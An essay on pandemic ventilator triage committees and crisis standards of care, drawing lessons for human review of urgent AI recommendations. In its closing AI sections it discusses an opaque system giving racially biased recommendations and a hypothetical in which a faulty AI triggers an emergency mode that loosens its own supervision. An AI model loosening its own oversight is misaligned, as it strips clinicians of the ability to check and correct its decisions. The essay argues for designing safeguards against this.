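# What pandemic ventilator triage committees teach about time-critical AI oversight

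## Why hospitals planned ventilator triage committees

A ventilator triage committee is a small group of senior clinicians who decide which patients get a breathing machine when a hospital doesn't have enough. Its members do not treat the patients they choose between. Some hospitals planned to use a single triage officer instead. Governments and hospitals in North America began planning for such committees in the mid-2000s, with an influenza pandemic in mind, and hurriedly revised their plans when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. The planners wanted decisions made quickly enough to save patients, but they also wanted someone able to check those decisions and answer for them. People who design human checks on urgent AI recommendations face much the same problem.

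### What a shortage of ventilators does

A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who can no longer breathe well enough alone, usually through a tube in the windpipe. It supports the patient's breathing while the lungs recover, but it does not cure pneumonia. In *Simulating crisis triage*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted 24,138 days of ventilator use among 2,365 adults in one New York City hospital system during the first COVID-19 surge. That is about ten days per patient, during which nobody else could use the machine.

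Most hospital shortages leave patients somewhat worse off, as when staff stretch dialysis or swap one drug for another. *The Toughest Triage*, from the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics, quotes a March 2020 article in which the physician Robert Truog and two colleagues argued that ventilators are different. Doctors typically have only a limited window in which to save a patient whose breathing is failing, and a patient who depends fully on the machine will usually die within minutes of losing it. Doctors must therefore decide quickly, and in many cases nobody can undo the decision.

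In ordinary medicine, a doctor who took a ventilator from a patient who was doing fairly well would face civil or criminal liability, as the health law professor Diane Hoffman explained in MPR News' *Ventilator shortages loom as states ponder rules for rationing* (2020). Crisis standards of care are emergency rules that let hospitals ration care and give less than normal care when resources run out. According to Hoffman, a governor who declares an emergency can, in most US states, suspend laws that would otherwise prevent rationing.

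*Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, a National Academy of Medicine paper, places these rules at the far end of a three-stage scale. Conventional care is the normal state. In contingency care, staff adapt their practices without adding much risk for patients. Care becomes crisis care when the shortage forces decisions that put a patient or provider at risk of a poor outcome. The line between contingency and crisis is blurred for many resources, but the paper automatically treats a ventilator shortage as a crisis.

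### From Ontario to New York

Written protocols for this situation are fairly recent. *Ethical Dilemmas in Covid-19 Medical Care* (Fink, 2020) traces them to the anthrax letters of 2001, after which the US government convened experts on how to ration treatment following a mass attack. After SARS strained intensive care in Toronto in 2003, Canadian doctors took up ideas that Frederick Burkle, a physician who had served in Vietnam, had developed for victims of bioterrorism.

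The result was Ontario's plan of April 2006, which CIDRAP News' *Pandemic triage plan addresses tough ventilator decisions* (2006) described as one of the first triage plans for pandemic influenza. The planners modeled a pandemic in which 35 percent of the population fell ill within six weeks. At the peak, influenza patients alone would need 171 percent of the province's intensive care beds and 118 percent of its ventilators. Other patients already filled more than 90 percent of those beds on an ordinary day. The working group's report, *Critical Care During a Pandemic* (Christian, 2006), made triage the last step, after hospitals had scaled back elective surgery, redeployed staff and limited intensive care to a few key treatments.

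The group looked for an existing triage system that would suit critically ill medical patients and found none. Military systems were designed for wounds. Researchers' severity scores predicted deaths in intensive care reasonably well, but they were cumbersome and nobody had validated them for restricting treatment. So the group assembled its own tool, with criteria for admitting patients to intensive care or excluding them, a score, and later checks to identify patients who were not improving. The group also asked the province to train triage officers and appoint a central triage committee.

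In March 2006, New York's health department asked the State Task Force on Life and the Law, a standing panel on bioethics, to consider how to allocate ventilators. The panel released a draft in 2007 that drew heavily on Ontario's plan. After public comment and 13 focus groups, it issued the final version, *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015). *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020), written by two of the panel's staff, describes what changed. The final version defined survival as surviving the present illness, because estimates of longer survival invite judgments about whose life is worth more. It no longer excluded patients on kidney dialysis, since dialysis does not predict death in the short term. It also let each hospital choose between a triage officer and a committee, because some rural hospitals lack the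 staff for a committee.

Much of the concern came from how few ventilators New York had to spare. In 2015, by the state's count, its acute care hospitals had 7,241 ventilators and the state had stockpiled another 1,750, for a total of 8,991. Patients were using about 85 percent of the hospital ventilators on a typical day, so only 2,836 were free, including the stockpile. The Task Force compared that supply with the need in two imagined pandemics.

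| | Moderate pandemic (like 1957 or 1968) | Severe pandemic (like 1918) |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilators needed in the peak week | 2,264 | 18,619 |
| Ventilators free | 2,836 | 2,836 |
| Surplus or shortfall | +572 | −15,783 |

The shortfall of 15,783 ventilators is a rough estimate. Nobody knows how many patients in 1918 would have needed a ventilator, so the Task Force multiplied the moderate scenario by 8.22, the ratio between the death rates of the 1918 and 1968 pandemics. It warned that this method probably overestimates the need. The case for planning hardly depends on the estimate, because a pandemic with a peak only about 25% higher than the moderate scenario's would have used up every spare ventilator in the state. Cancelling elective surgery would raise that threshold somewhat.

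Han and Koch explain why the Task Force thought buying more ventilators would not work. Hospitals would still lack trained staff to run the extra machines and care for the patients on them. Different hospitals use different models, which makes it hard to lend machines or train people across sites. Most hospitals lease their ventilators because owning them is not cost-effective.

### Who chooses, and how

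If ventilators run out anyway, someone has to choose who gets one. The Task Force considered first-come, first-served, but objected that it favors people with good information and reliable transport. A lottery would treat everyone alike but give ventilators to some patients who are too sick to benefit. If bedside doctors decided, they would have to weigh their duty to their own patients against the needs of strangers while exhausted, and similar patients would be treated differently in different hospitals. The Task Force settled on clinical rules that someone other than the treating doctor applies. The guidelines call this role separation "role sequestration."

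Suppose a woman with severe pneumonia reaches a New York hospital while the guidelines are in force. Her doctor checks that she has no condition that would kill her almost at once even with full treatment, then collects the data for her SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score, which totals 0 to 24 points for dysfunction in six organ systems and is higher for sicker patients. The data go to the triage committee, which never meets her and ideally does not know who she is. The committee gives her a color code, in this case red, which means that she will probably recover with a ventilator and probably not without one. Red patients get ventilators first, and a lottery picks between those with about the same chance of recovery. She gets a ventilator for a time trial, a fixed period after which the committee reassesses her, first at 48 hours, then at 120, then every 48 hours. If she has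 not improved enough and a red patient is waiting, the committee may reallocate the ventilator and she receives other treatment and palliative care instead. A procedural appeal could stop that decision before it takes effect, but only if the committee applied the rules wrongly, for instance by overlooking one of the clinical criteria. In a periodic retrospective review, reviewers go through all the cases to see whether the committee followed the guidelines and how later decisions could be better.

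All of this was design. The Task Force itself wrote in 2015 that its protocols were untested in actual circumstances.

### The spring of 2020

By late March 2020, it seemed that hospitals would have to ration ventilators. Doctors in northern Italy were already choosing between patients by age and health. Governor Andrew Cuomo said that New York had 6,000 ventilators and would need 30,000 more, and a spokesman for the hospitals' trade group told ABC News that they were "awaiting some kind of state guidance." When a reporter asked how the state would decide who got a ventilator, Cuomo replied, "There's no protocol," although the state's guidelines had been public for more than four years. The president of the state medical society reported that some emergency physicians were being told to use their best judgment and that they were on their own.

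Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State During the Coronavirus Disease*, found public guidance on allocating ventilators in only 26 states, and it differed significantly between them. A patient's chances could therefore depend on the state where they were treated.

New York never put its guidelines into force. The bioethicist Martin Strosberg writes that Ellis Hospital had a triage policy that could take effect only after the state acted, so the policy was never used. Fortunately, the hospital never ran out of ventilators. Arizona and New Mexico declared crisis standards but left ventilator triage to the hospitals, and apparently none used it. Most of the plans were never activated, with a few exceptions such as a hospital in Anchorage, Alaska, which activated its crisis rules in 2021.

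Some physicians did ration ventilation. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* reports confidential accounts from physicians who had not offered it to patients who would have received it in normal times. Some relied on early, overly pessimistic data about older patients, and others were mistaken about what the hospital had left. In one case, the clinician did not know that the state had just delivered several ventilators, but was warned in time. The committees were supposed to replace decisions like these, made by one clinician at the bedside.

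Fink, a physician and reporter who had followed the plans since 2009, draws a different lesson from the same months. Open talk of rationing horrified people and prompted a rush to build ventilators, convert other breathing devices and expand intensive care units, which helped to avoid rationing. On this view, a triage plan may be useful partly because it frightens people into making rationing unnecessary. That seems plausible for New York, but it doesn't help a hospital where those efforts fail.

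Because activations were so rare, the evidence about triage committees consists mainly of policy texts and simulations. In a simulation, researchers apply a plan's rules to the records of patients whom hospitals treated normally. Walsh and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to test rival triage rules on real patients. Their platform runs eight allocation strategies 10,000 times each on the New York records, but they have not yet published the survival results. In the main analysis, they assume that every patient who is refused a ventilator, or loses one, dies. Simulations can estimate how many people a rule would have saved, but they provide much less evidence about whether a tired committee would have applied the rule correctly or how long an appeal would have taken.

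During Superstorm Sandy in 2012, Bellevue Hospital in New York City expected to lose power within two hours. It adapted Ontario's plan and convened a triage committee to choose which six intensive care patients would get electricity from a backup generator.

### When the recommendation comes from a machine

The editorial *Five things every clinician should know about AI ethics in intensive care* (Shaw, Sethi and Block, 2021) opens with an invented case. A doctor has just admitted two COVID-19 patients to intensive care. They seem equally ill and both need a ventilator, but only one is available. The hospital uses an AI system to recommend who should get scarce resources, to reduce subjectivity and take treating clinicians out of triage decisions. The system recommends the White patient over the Black patient, without showing the data or a reason.

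The hospital in the story wants from its software roughly what New York wanted from a committee, but it gets less. Anyone can read New York's scoring rules in advance and ask the committee how it applied them, whereas the doctor in the story receives only an answer. Shaw and colleagues also hold that clinicians remain ethically and legally responsible for treatment decisions, so the doctor is still answerable for a decision they are supposed to have no part in.

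Shaw and colleagues argue that to question the recommendation, the doctor needs to know how developers trained the algorithm, how the training data relate to these two patients, and how patients have fared when hospitals used it. Black patients in the United States often receive worse care, so an algorithm that estimates survival from past records may rate a Black patient's chances lower and perpetuate the inequity. Shaw and colleagues cite a system that directed fewer resources to Black patients because it relied on past spending, even though those patients did not need less care. Nobody can investigate such a flaw at the bedside in the short time available to treat a patient whose lungs are failing, so someone has to do it before the patients arrive.

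Human oversight means supervision of an AI system by people with the authority and the means to change what it does. The doctor in the case may have the authority to overrule the system but has hardly any means of telling when to do so. The system's output is also a time-critical recommendation, which means its value falls quickly while someone waits to act on it. A thorough review can finish too late to help the patient, and quickly approving whatever the system recommends is not useful oversight. Triage planners faced the same time pressure, and much of what they designed moved the slow work to before or after the decision.

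## Deciding when emergency rules begin and end

A hospital that has written its rationing rules in advance still needs someone to decide when to start using them. Doctors ration on their own if the decision comes too late, and patients get worse care than the hospital could have given them if it comes too early. In the United States, state officials and individual hospitals both made this decision during the pandemic, on quite different grounds.

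### Who declares, and on what signal

The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, included a formal declaration in its definition of crisis standards in 2009 and 2012, and many plans came to rely on a state declaration. According to *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, this approach assumed that ventilators and other life-saving resources would run out together, but they didn't. Early in the pandemic, for example, hospitals ran critically short of protective equipment and usually coped without state action.

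Idaho had one of the more demanding procedures. A hospital had to ask the state for resources and show that it had exhausted every other source and could not transfer patients. It also had to show that the shortage was disrupting care in general, including surgery, according to Idaho Reports' *What do crisis standards of care mean for Idaho* (2021). An advisory committee considered the request, and the director of the state health department decided.

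Kootenai Health, a hospital in northern Idaho, planned to make its request once it had to treat patients in converted classrooms, where it had added 22 beds, according to Boise State Public Radio (2021). On September 3, 2021, the hospital had 93 COVID-19 patients, more than a third of whom needed critical care. The committee met three days later. The director activated crisis standards in the north that day and extended them to the whole state on September 16, according to the timeline in Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *Idaho deactivates crisis standards of care as conditions improve* (2022).

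Because a committee can be hard to assemble in a disaster, Idaho's health board approved a second route in December 2020 that let the director act alone if events moved quickly (Boise State Public Radio, 2020). One board member, Wendy Jaquet, objected that this was "a huge amount of power for the director," according to East Idaho News' *Idaho health leaders OK crisis health care rationing rule*.

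Some plans tried to avoid arguments over when emergency rules apply by setting a numerical threshold. A 2020 review of state plans, *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic*, praised Arizona's for its well-defined indicators and triggers. But the National Academy of Medicine paper reports that statewide thresholds, such as having no intensive care beds left, generally failed, either because hospitals found ways to stretch capacity beyond the threshold or because some hospitals crossed it while others still had room. The paper recommends that hospitals in a region agree on a threshold, such as a staffing ratio, so that they all mean the same thing when they report a crisis.

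### Anchorage, September 2021

Providence Alaska Medical Center in Anchorage is the largest hospital in a state where moving a patient can take several flights. On Saturday, September 11, three physicians told the chief of staff, Kristen Solana Walkinshaw, that they had started rationing care. KTOO's *How Alaska's largest hospital reached its tipping point* reports that the hospital called in its triage team that day for the first time. Four patients needed continuous dialysis, in which a machine does the work of the kidneys around the clock, and the hospital had the staff and equipment for two. Solana Walkinshaw called an emergency meeting of the medical staff's executive committee for Sunday, and the doctors told the public on Tuesday.

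The trigger was a report from doctors that rationing had already begun. Ryan Webb, a spokesman for the medical staff, acknowledged that the decision to declare was subjective, according to Alaska Public Media's *As Providence moves to crisis care, other Alaska hospitals grow strained*. Several other facilities had not declared, although the head of the state hospital association said they were in a very similar position and one had come within hours of running out of oxygen for patients who needed high flows of it.

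The state took longer. Alaska had no statute on crisis standards, so on September 22 its health commissioner signed an order that allowed hospitals to use them with some legal protection. A hospital could notify the state health department, and a 15-member committee would then meet to suggest alternatives and other help (Alaska Department of Health and Social Services, *Public Health Emergency Order Addendum*, 2021). On October 2, at the committee's request, the commissioner activated the state's standards for 20 facilities (Alaska Department of Health and Social Services, *Alaska activates the State's Crisis Standards of Care*, 2021). At least three of them had already declared crisis standards on their own (MPR News, *Alaska allows hospitals to ration care amid COVID spike*, 2021). Hospitals still made the decisions about individual patients. Providence's triage team had been available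 for three weeks when the state activated its standards.

The team had ruled in at least eight cases by early October. That figure comes from Providence's chief medical officer, Michael Bernstein, in a Wall Street Journal report that Advisory Board's *'Choices we never wanted to make'* (2021) summarized. No complete count seems to be public, and outcomes are known for only a few patients:

- Of the four patients who needed continuous dialysis in September, two received it. One of the others died, and the fourth was alive in palliative care on September 20, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska reports five new COVID-19 deaths and 2,000 infections* (2021).
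- The same article mentions a decision about which patient to intubate when there were too few intensive care beds. It does not give the outcome.
- The Journal described two critically ill COVID-19 patients who needed the same dialysis machine. The one who had to wait died. This may be a separate case or a different account of the September one.

At least one patient, and perhaps two, died after the team gave scarce treatment to others. Nobody can say whether treatment would have saved them. The team's cases may understate the harm from the shortage. Solana Walkinshaw described another patient, who died in a rural hospital while waiting for a bed in Anchorage for a heart procedure.

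Anchorage is one of the few real activations, but it only partly tests ventilator triage. Most of the known cases involved dialysis, and none of these accounts describes the team taking a machine from a patient already using it.

### Rationing that nobody declares

Elsewhere, leaders often held back from declaring a crisis. The National Academy of Medicine paper attributes this to political concerns and to doubts about who had the authority, who would be liable and which shortages were serious enough. Some areas where doctors had to make painful choices over ventilators or oxygen never received a declaration. Other jurisdictions declared a crisis too early, before they had tried to move patients to hospitals with room, and none of those ended up rationing openly.

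The *Hospital Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation Annex*, a template from ASPR TRACIE, the US health department's information service for emergency planners, notes that hospitals also struggled to decide when to use a triage team. They were unsure whether the team should rule on who gets dialysis or only on removing life support. This uncertainty left many clinicians to make these choices without clinical or institutional support.

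The template warns against "implicit triage," in which a clinician withholds treatment they would normally give and doesn't tell the patient or family that the situation is the reason. For example, a doctor might decide not to intubate an elderly patient and tell the family that it "wouldn't help," when nobody knows the prognosis. The family then has no reason to appeal, and a later reviewer would find little because the decision looks like an ordinary clinical judgment in the medical record.

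Butler, Wightman and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 clinicians, nearly all physicians, in California, Idaho, Minnesota and Texas for *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity*. One in Minnesota had two patients waiting for a single place in a long-term care hospital and chose the one who was about 50 over the one who was 80, describing the choice as "me, in that moment, deciding I pick you."

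Clinicians who had worked under a declaration told Butler and colleagues that it changed little at the bedside, and some thought its main purpose was to attract outside help or public attention. One clinician in Idaho said the hospital had never activated its triage committee, so beds went to whoever came first or happened to call when a bed opened. Butler and colleagues had a small sample and recruited partly through participants' own contacts, so we can't use their study to estimate how common this was. But these accounts suggest that a declaration is of little use unless it activates the triage team.

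In *Association between critical care occupancy and code status decisions during resource scarcity*, Bex, Guinness and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of implicit triage in hospital records. Swiss officials never applied the national guidelines for intensive care triage, partly because the shortage varied between regions and over time and partly because of the possible political implications. The study covers 2,122 adults admitted to Geneva University Hospitals with COVID-19 during two waves in 2020. The researchers checked whether each patient's code status, a note of which life-saving treatments staff should attempt, ruled out intensive care.

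They then compared these notes with how full the critical care units were on the day of admission, as a percentage of the beds available on March 1, 2020, before the hospital added more. The comparison adjusted for age, other illnesses, the severity of breathing problems and several social factors.

| Critical care occupancy at admission | Odds of a code ruling out intensive care, relative to occupancy below 100% | 95% confidence interval |
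|---|---|---|
| 100–119% | 1.61 | 1.11–2.32 |
| 120–139% | 1.59 | 1.11–2.28 |
| 140% or more | 1.71 | 1.06–2.76 |

These notes affected care, since only 5 of the 357 patients whose initial code ruled out intensive care were later admitted to it. Patients with private hospital insurance had about half the odds of receiving such a code (odds ratio 0.52), even though the insurance does not cover a separate intensive care unit. Bex and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been more vocal about their wishes or had senior doctors who argued for them more effectively.

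The findings suggest that doctors were rationing, but don't prove it. The hospital did not record the reasons for each code, so some patients may have declined intensive care themselves. The researchers also had no measure of frailty. When they left out 302 patients whose do-not-resuscitate notes did not mention intensive care, the first odds ratio fell to 1.50 and lost statistical significance. The hospital had also expanded, so it could still have had free beds when occupancy was above 100 percent. If doctors were rationing, this makes the finding more worrying, because they may have ruled patients out of intensive care when beds were still available.

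### Central and local triggers

The main argument for a central trigger is consistency. *Optimizing Scarce Resource Allocation During COVID-19*, an account of a coalition of hospitals in San Diego County, argues that triage is fair only if it works the same way across all hospital systems. In Anchorage in mid-September, whether a patient had a triage team could depend on their hospital. A state or regional body can also see where beds are free and move patients before anyone has to ration.

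The argument for a local trigger is that it can be faster. Providence called its team on the day its doctors raised the alarm, three weeks before the state's activation. But central bodies can also act quickly, as Idaho's committee and director did within a day in September 2021. Much of the delay may come earlier, while managers decide whether to ask them to act. One Idaho clinician told Butler and colleagues that the intensive care doctors wanted a statewide declaration, but their administrators did not think they were in crisis.

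ASPR TRACIE's template ties the level of review to the possible harm, so less depends on the declaration. Clinicians can make minor adjustments alone. If they need to shorten dialysis sessions, they consult a colleague and report it to the hospital's emergency leadership. A triage team steps in when patients compete for a life-saving machine or when someone proposes to withdraw one. Before any of this, the hospital should have tried to get more supplies or transfer patients, and should have told the regional coalition and the state about the shortage. A doctor can therefore get a second opinion without waiting for a governor, but the template still expects the state to be involved before a team withdraws life support.

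This seems better than a purely central or purely local trigger because the hospital can act as soon as the shortage appears, and others learn of it in time to help. But it is a template, and there is little evidence that hospitals can follow it during a surge.

### How the rules lapse

Emergency rules ended in several ways. Most of the examples here come from the Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2022), which lists activations of these standards across the country.

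| Place | Began | Scope | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | September 2021 | The north, then the whole state | Director ended them by district in November and December |
| Alaska | October 2021 | 20 named facilities | No fixed date; hospitals stopped at different times |
| New Mexico | October 2021 | Hospitals statewide | Expired after 23 days |
| Colorado | November 2021 | Health care staffing only | State ended them in February 2022 |
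| Nebraska Medicine | January 2022 | One hospital system | Hospital ended them after 25 days |
| District of Columbia | January 2022 | Health care facilities in the District | Expired after five weeks |

Alaska's standards were to last until hospitals could again provide usual care to everyone. Fairbanks Memorial Hospital dropped them in early November, when it had fewer patients and could transfer them more easily, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska hospital leader hopeful about virus hospitalizations* (2021). Providence stopped using them in mid-November.

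Alaska Native Medical Center was slower to end its crisis standards. It adopted them on October 1, when its administrator said they were not yet affecting who received care, as KTOO's *Alaska Native Medical Center is the third hospital to move to crisis* (2021) reported. Two months later it had not needed them for weeks but kept them in place for "future flexibility," according to Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska reports over 300 COVID-19 cases and 1 death Wednesday* (2021). There is no sign that this harmed anyone, but the hospital could have returned to crisis care without justifying the decision again.

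A fixed expiry date forces someone to make the case for extending emergency rules, but renewal can become routine. New Hampshire ordered its plan activated in April 2020, and in May 2021 it renewed the authority to activate the plan for another 90 days. The Idaho Legislature's *Crisis Standards of Care Act* (2022) sets no automatic end date and relies on reporting instead. The director must normally explain the exact shortage to the governor and legislative leaders within a week, with a plan to relieve it. Each facility using crisis standards must report daily on whether it still needs them.

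### Switching an AI system into emergency mode

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend who gets an intensive care bed, and a clinician normally studies each recommendation before acting on it. During a surge, the hospital might let one person quickly check each recommendation, with a fuller review the next day. Someone has to decide when this emergency mode starts.

Providence's declaration in Anchorage brought more scrutiny to each choice, because a team took over decisions that individual doctors had been making. An emergency mode for AI would reduce scrutiny and save busy people time, so a hospital might enter it too early and stay in it too long, whereas governors had political reasons to declare too late. But if the mode is too hard to enter, staff who can't keep up may approve recommendations unread and record them as reviewed, which would hide the problem much as implicit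 triage does.

A reasonable design would let the senior clinician on shift start the mode for one unit and one type of decision, much as Colorado limited an activation to staffing. Someone outside the unit would hear of it immediately and could end it. The signal for starting the mode should be something staff can observe, like Kootenai's classrooms. One possible signal is that recommendations are waiting for review longer than they remain useful. The AI system should not be able to start the mode or be the only source of the signal, because a faulty system could then loosen its own supervision.

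The emergency mode should probably expire after hours rather than weeks, with full review resuming unless the person outside the unit records a new reason to continue. That person would need to decide before the deadline, because an abrupt return to full review during a surge could delay the decisions the mode was meant to speed up.

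## Separate triage officers and committees, and how well they judged

Once emergency rules are in force, many plans take the choice between patients away from the doctors who treat them and give it to a separate triage officer or committee. The people who decide then know less about each patient than the treating doctors do, so these plans depend heavily on how well they can judge patients they do not treat.

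### How New York separated the roles

Under the 2015 guidelines of the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law, a triage officer or committee with no direct contact with patients decides who gets or keeps a ventilator. The attending physician, who is in charge of the patient's care, supplies the clinical data and continues to care for the patient whatever the decision.

The main reason for the separation was to spare bedside doctors a conflict of interest, since a doctor who has to decide whether to withhold a patient's ventilator can't also argue wholeheartedly for that patient. Separation also lets a hospital give the decision to a senior clinician, who can track in real time how many ventilators are free and apply the same standard to a whole group of patients. The Task Force expected it to reduce stress and burnout too, for both the bedside doctors and the people deciding.

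Some of these benefits don't require full separation. A hospital could get seniority and consistency by having one experienced doctor approve every bedside decision, even if that doctor also had patients on the ward. But avoiding the conflict of interest requires a decider who isn't treating any of the patients competing for a ventilator.

The Task Force thought triage officers would probably know some of the patients. It therefore asked hospitals to keep patients' identities from them, and officers and committee members to recuse themselves where appropriate. When someone does, the hospital needs a qualified substitute who is not currently treating patients. That person may be hard to find during a surge, when senior clinicians are most needed on the wards.

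### One officer or several people

The Task Force's 2007 draft suggested a single triage officer, which fits how intensive care units already work. The intensivist on duty (a doctor who specializes in intensive care) normally decides who comes into the unit and who is well enough to leave. One person can decide quickly and is likely to treat similar cases alike.

But the officer might have an overwhelming amount of data to review, and someone has to take over if the officer falls ill. The Task Force suggested rotating the job among a small group to prevent burnout. Rotation loses some of the consistency that made a single officer attractive, because different officers may judge the same patient differently. Some small hospitals have no intensivist to appoint.

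A committee shares the strain among its members. It can also include an ethicist or a chaplain, which may reassure the public, although the Task Force expected them to contribute little to decisions based only on clinical factors. However, a committee needs more staff, and its members may disagree or be unavailable. The Task Force recommended an odd number of members, such as three or five, to avoid ties.

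In practice, a committee may work much like a single officer. *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* studied eight triage teams from four Dutch hospitals, using files on fictitious patients. The intensivists often had the most decisive role because they had the most experience in predicting who survives critical illness. Some teams also used considerations outside the national guidelines, for example to avoid ranking patients by age group. Deferring to the person who knows most may be sensible, but the other members then act as a check only if they ask for reasons.

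### How other plans divided the work

Of the 26 state guidelines that Piscitello and colleagues reviewed, 15 recommended a triage committee independent of patient care. The other 11 did not say who should decide. Twenty-two of the 26 discussed withdrawing ventilators from patients to give them to others, so at least seven of the 11 discussed this step without naming anyone to decide on it.

Washington State divided the work more finely than New York. Washington State Department of Health's *Triage Teams Operational Guidebook* (2021) assigns four tasks to different people:

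| Who | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician, preferably from the treating team | Fills in a form on the patient's condition every 24 hours | Must leave out details that don't affect survival, such as homelessness |
| Triage team | Places the patient in one of five priority levels | Sees only the form, not the full medical record, and may not discuss the case with the treating team |
| Allocator | Gives out the beds or machines in order of priority | Has no part in treatment or triage, and need not be a clinician |
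| Communications team | Tells the treating team and the family | Must support the decision when speaking to the family |

The triage team consists of two or three senior clinicians, at least one of them a physician, with an ethicist and a record keeper. The hospital keeps the patient's race, address and record number on a separate form that the team does not see. A random tracking number links it to the form the team uses.

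In the guidebook's example, 50 patients need 35 staffed intensive care beds. The triage team places seven patients in the top level, 13 in the next and 11 in the third. The allocator gives all 31 of them beds, then uses tiebreaking rules to allocate the last four beds among 17 patients in the fourth level. The team never has to say that a particular person will go without a bed.

A hospital that can't staff a team can send its forms to a regional team, whose members may work remotely from anywhere in the state. In San Diego County, according to *Optimizing Scarce Resource Allocation During COVID-19*, each of the 22 acute care hospitals could use a single triage officer or a small team of a senior critical care physician and another experienced physician or nurse. Hospitals with few or no intensivists would get help from other hospitals by telemedicine.

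San Diego trained its officers by video, with more than 70 people at a time practicing the protocol on five cases. The exercises exposed a problem in the protocol, which the planners fixed. The officers also asked to see the other hospitals' supplies in real time, so hospitals could share equipment before one of them ran out. Washington's triage team, by contrast, has to judge each patient from the form alone.

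*Operation of a triage committee for advanced life support* (Herreros, Ruiz de Luna and colleagues, 2022) describes the real patients whom a committee at Alcorcón Foundation University Hospital in Spain evaluated during the first wave, when it had to select the best candidates for life support. Real cases are a poor test of accuracy, because if a committee refuses someone a ventilator and the patient dies, nobody learns whether the patient would have survived with it. To test the committee's judgment, researchers need patients who received full treatment and whose outcomes they already know.

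### Eleven teams in Washington State

Butler, Webster and colleagues ran such a test between December 2020 and February 2021 and reported it in *Functionality of Scarce Healthcare Resource Triage Teams During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022). They took the records of adults who had been in intensive care at a Seattle hospital in 2020, when it still had room for everyone. They chose a random day in each patient's stay and filled in a short form with what doctors knew that day. The form gave the patient's age, severe chronic illnesses, reason for admission, degree of lung injury and whether the patient was getting better or worse. It left out sex, race and the SOFA score, which Washington had dropped from its plan over doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness.

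Each team had at least two clinicians and one person with training or experience in bioethics. They met by video for up to 90 minutes. For each patient, they judged whether the person was likely to survive to leave the hospital if given all necessary care, then chose a priority category. The researchers ran 12 sessions but discarded one because its team had mistaken some example cases for strict definitions of the categories. In the other 11, 37 participants assessed 38 different patients, most of whom were on ventilators.

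The teams spent a median of 102 seconds on each patient, and half of the cases took between 50 and 268 seconds. They got through a median of 23 patients per session and at most 38. These times exclude general discussion of the process, and some cases took far longer than the median, so a hospital planning its shifts should probably allow about four minutes per patient. Even at that pace, a team that already has its data is unlikely to be the main source of delay. Collecting the data, assembling the team and telling the family could all take longer, and the simulation didn't cover those steps.

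The teams' predictions matched the patients' actual outcomes in a median of 71 percent of cases. The published error rates imply that about 58 percent of the judgments concerned survivors, so a team that always predicted survival would have been right only somewhat less often.

The teams were also better at recognizing survivors than patients who would die. They had predicted death 55.5 percent of the time for patients who died (the sensitivity) and survival 80.3 percent of the time for patients who survived (the specificity). Out of every 100 judgments, about 19 wrongly predicted survival and about 11 wrongly predicted death. In a real shortage, the patients wrongly expected to die could have lost a ventilator that would have helped save them, and those wrongly expected to live could have used ventilators that might have saved someone else.

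Butler and colleagues measured agreement between the teams with weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The result was 0.53, which the researchers call moderate. A patient's category therefore depended partly on which team got the form.

After the first eight sessions, the researchers changed the procedure. The teams had felt confident about patients who were very likely to live or die but unsure about those in between, so the researchers widened the middle categories. They narrowed the definition of a "striped" category, meant for a few conditions with an especially poor outlook, because some teams hadn't known how to use it. They explained in more detail where the form came from and what would happen after the team's decision. They also added sample cases for each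 category, because teams often reasoned by comparing a patient with earlier ones.

After these changes, accuracy rose from 68 to 76 percent and agreement between teams rose from 0.51 to 0.67. The table shows how many patients survived in each category, as a median across the teams.

| Category | Expected survival, first eight sessions | Actual survival | Expected survival, last three sessions | Actual survival |
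|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Over 75% | 78% | 90% or more | 75% |
| Orange | 50–75% | 42% | 50–89% | 67% |
| Yellow | 25–49% | 29% | 11–49% | 0% |
| Blue | Under 25% | 33% | 10% or less | 20% |
| Striped | Very poor | 50% | Very poor | Not used |

Red patients did clearly better than the rest in the first phase, so the teams could identify many of the people most likely to live, but they were worse at ranking the others. In both phases, blue patients survived more often than yellow ones, although blue was supposed to mean the worst chances of the four numbered bands. Half of the striped patients in the first phase left the hospital alive. The numbers in each category were small, and the second phase had only three sessions, so it is hard to tell whether the changes helped or the last teams were better. Washington adopted the new bands in its guidebook, along with sample cases.

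One member of New York's Task Force, Adrienne Asch, preferred a lottery because it ignores every factor that a decider might improperly consider. In the simulation, ten of the 11 teams predicted survival better than chance, and their top category contained more survivors than a random draw would have. A lottery would therefore probably save fewer lives than a committee. But the case for a committee is weaker in the lower categories, where the teams' rankings were unreliable.

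The study could not test several things that matter for a real committee. One researcher filled in every form from the hospital's records, and forms from many tired clinicians would probably vary more. The sample was too small to show whether the teams judged some racial groups or one sex less accurately. The teams also worked without families waiting for their decisions. The researchers did not ask the patients' own doctors to make the same predictions, so we can't tell from the study whether separating the roles made the judgments better or worse.

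### Would a single doctor do as well?

In *Single-rater reliability of a three-dimensional instrument for decision-making in tertiary triage*, Bushuven, Bentele and colleagues (2023) tested doctors who judged alone. In spring 2020, they sent 16 invented cases to about 80 physicians at five hospitals in southern Germany. Forty-seven responded and 29 finished. For each case, the doctors rated the patient's chance of survival, likely length of stay in intensive care and chance of recovering the ability to make decisions.

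Agreement between the doctors was low, with a kappa of 0.25 for survival, 0.33 for length of stay and 0.31 for decision-making. A total score can look precise even though it combines the disagreements in all the individual ratings. When the researchers converted the ratings to points and added them up, kappa fell to 0.13, which is close to chance.

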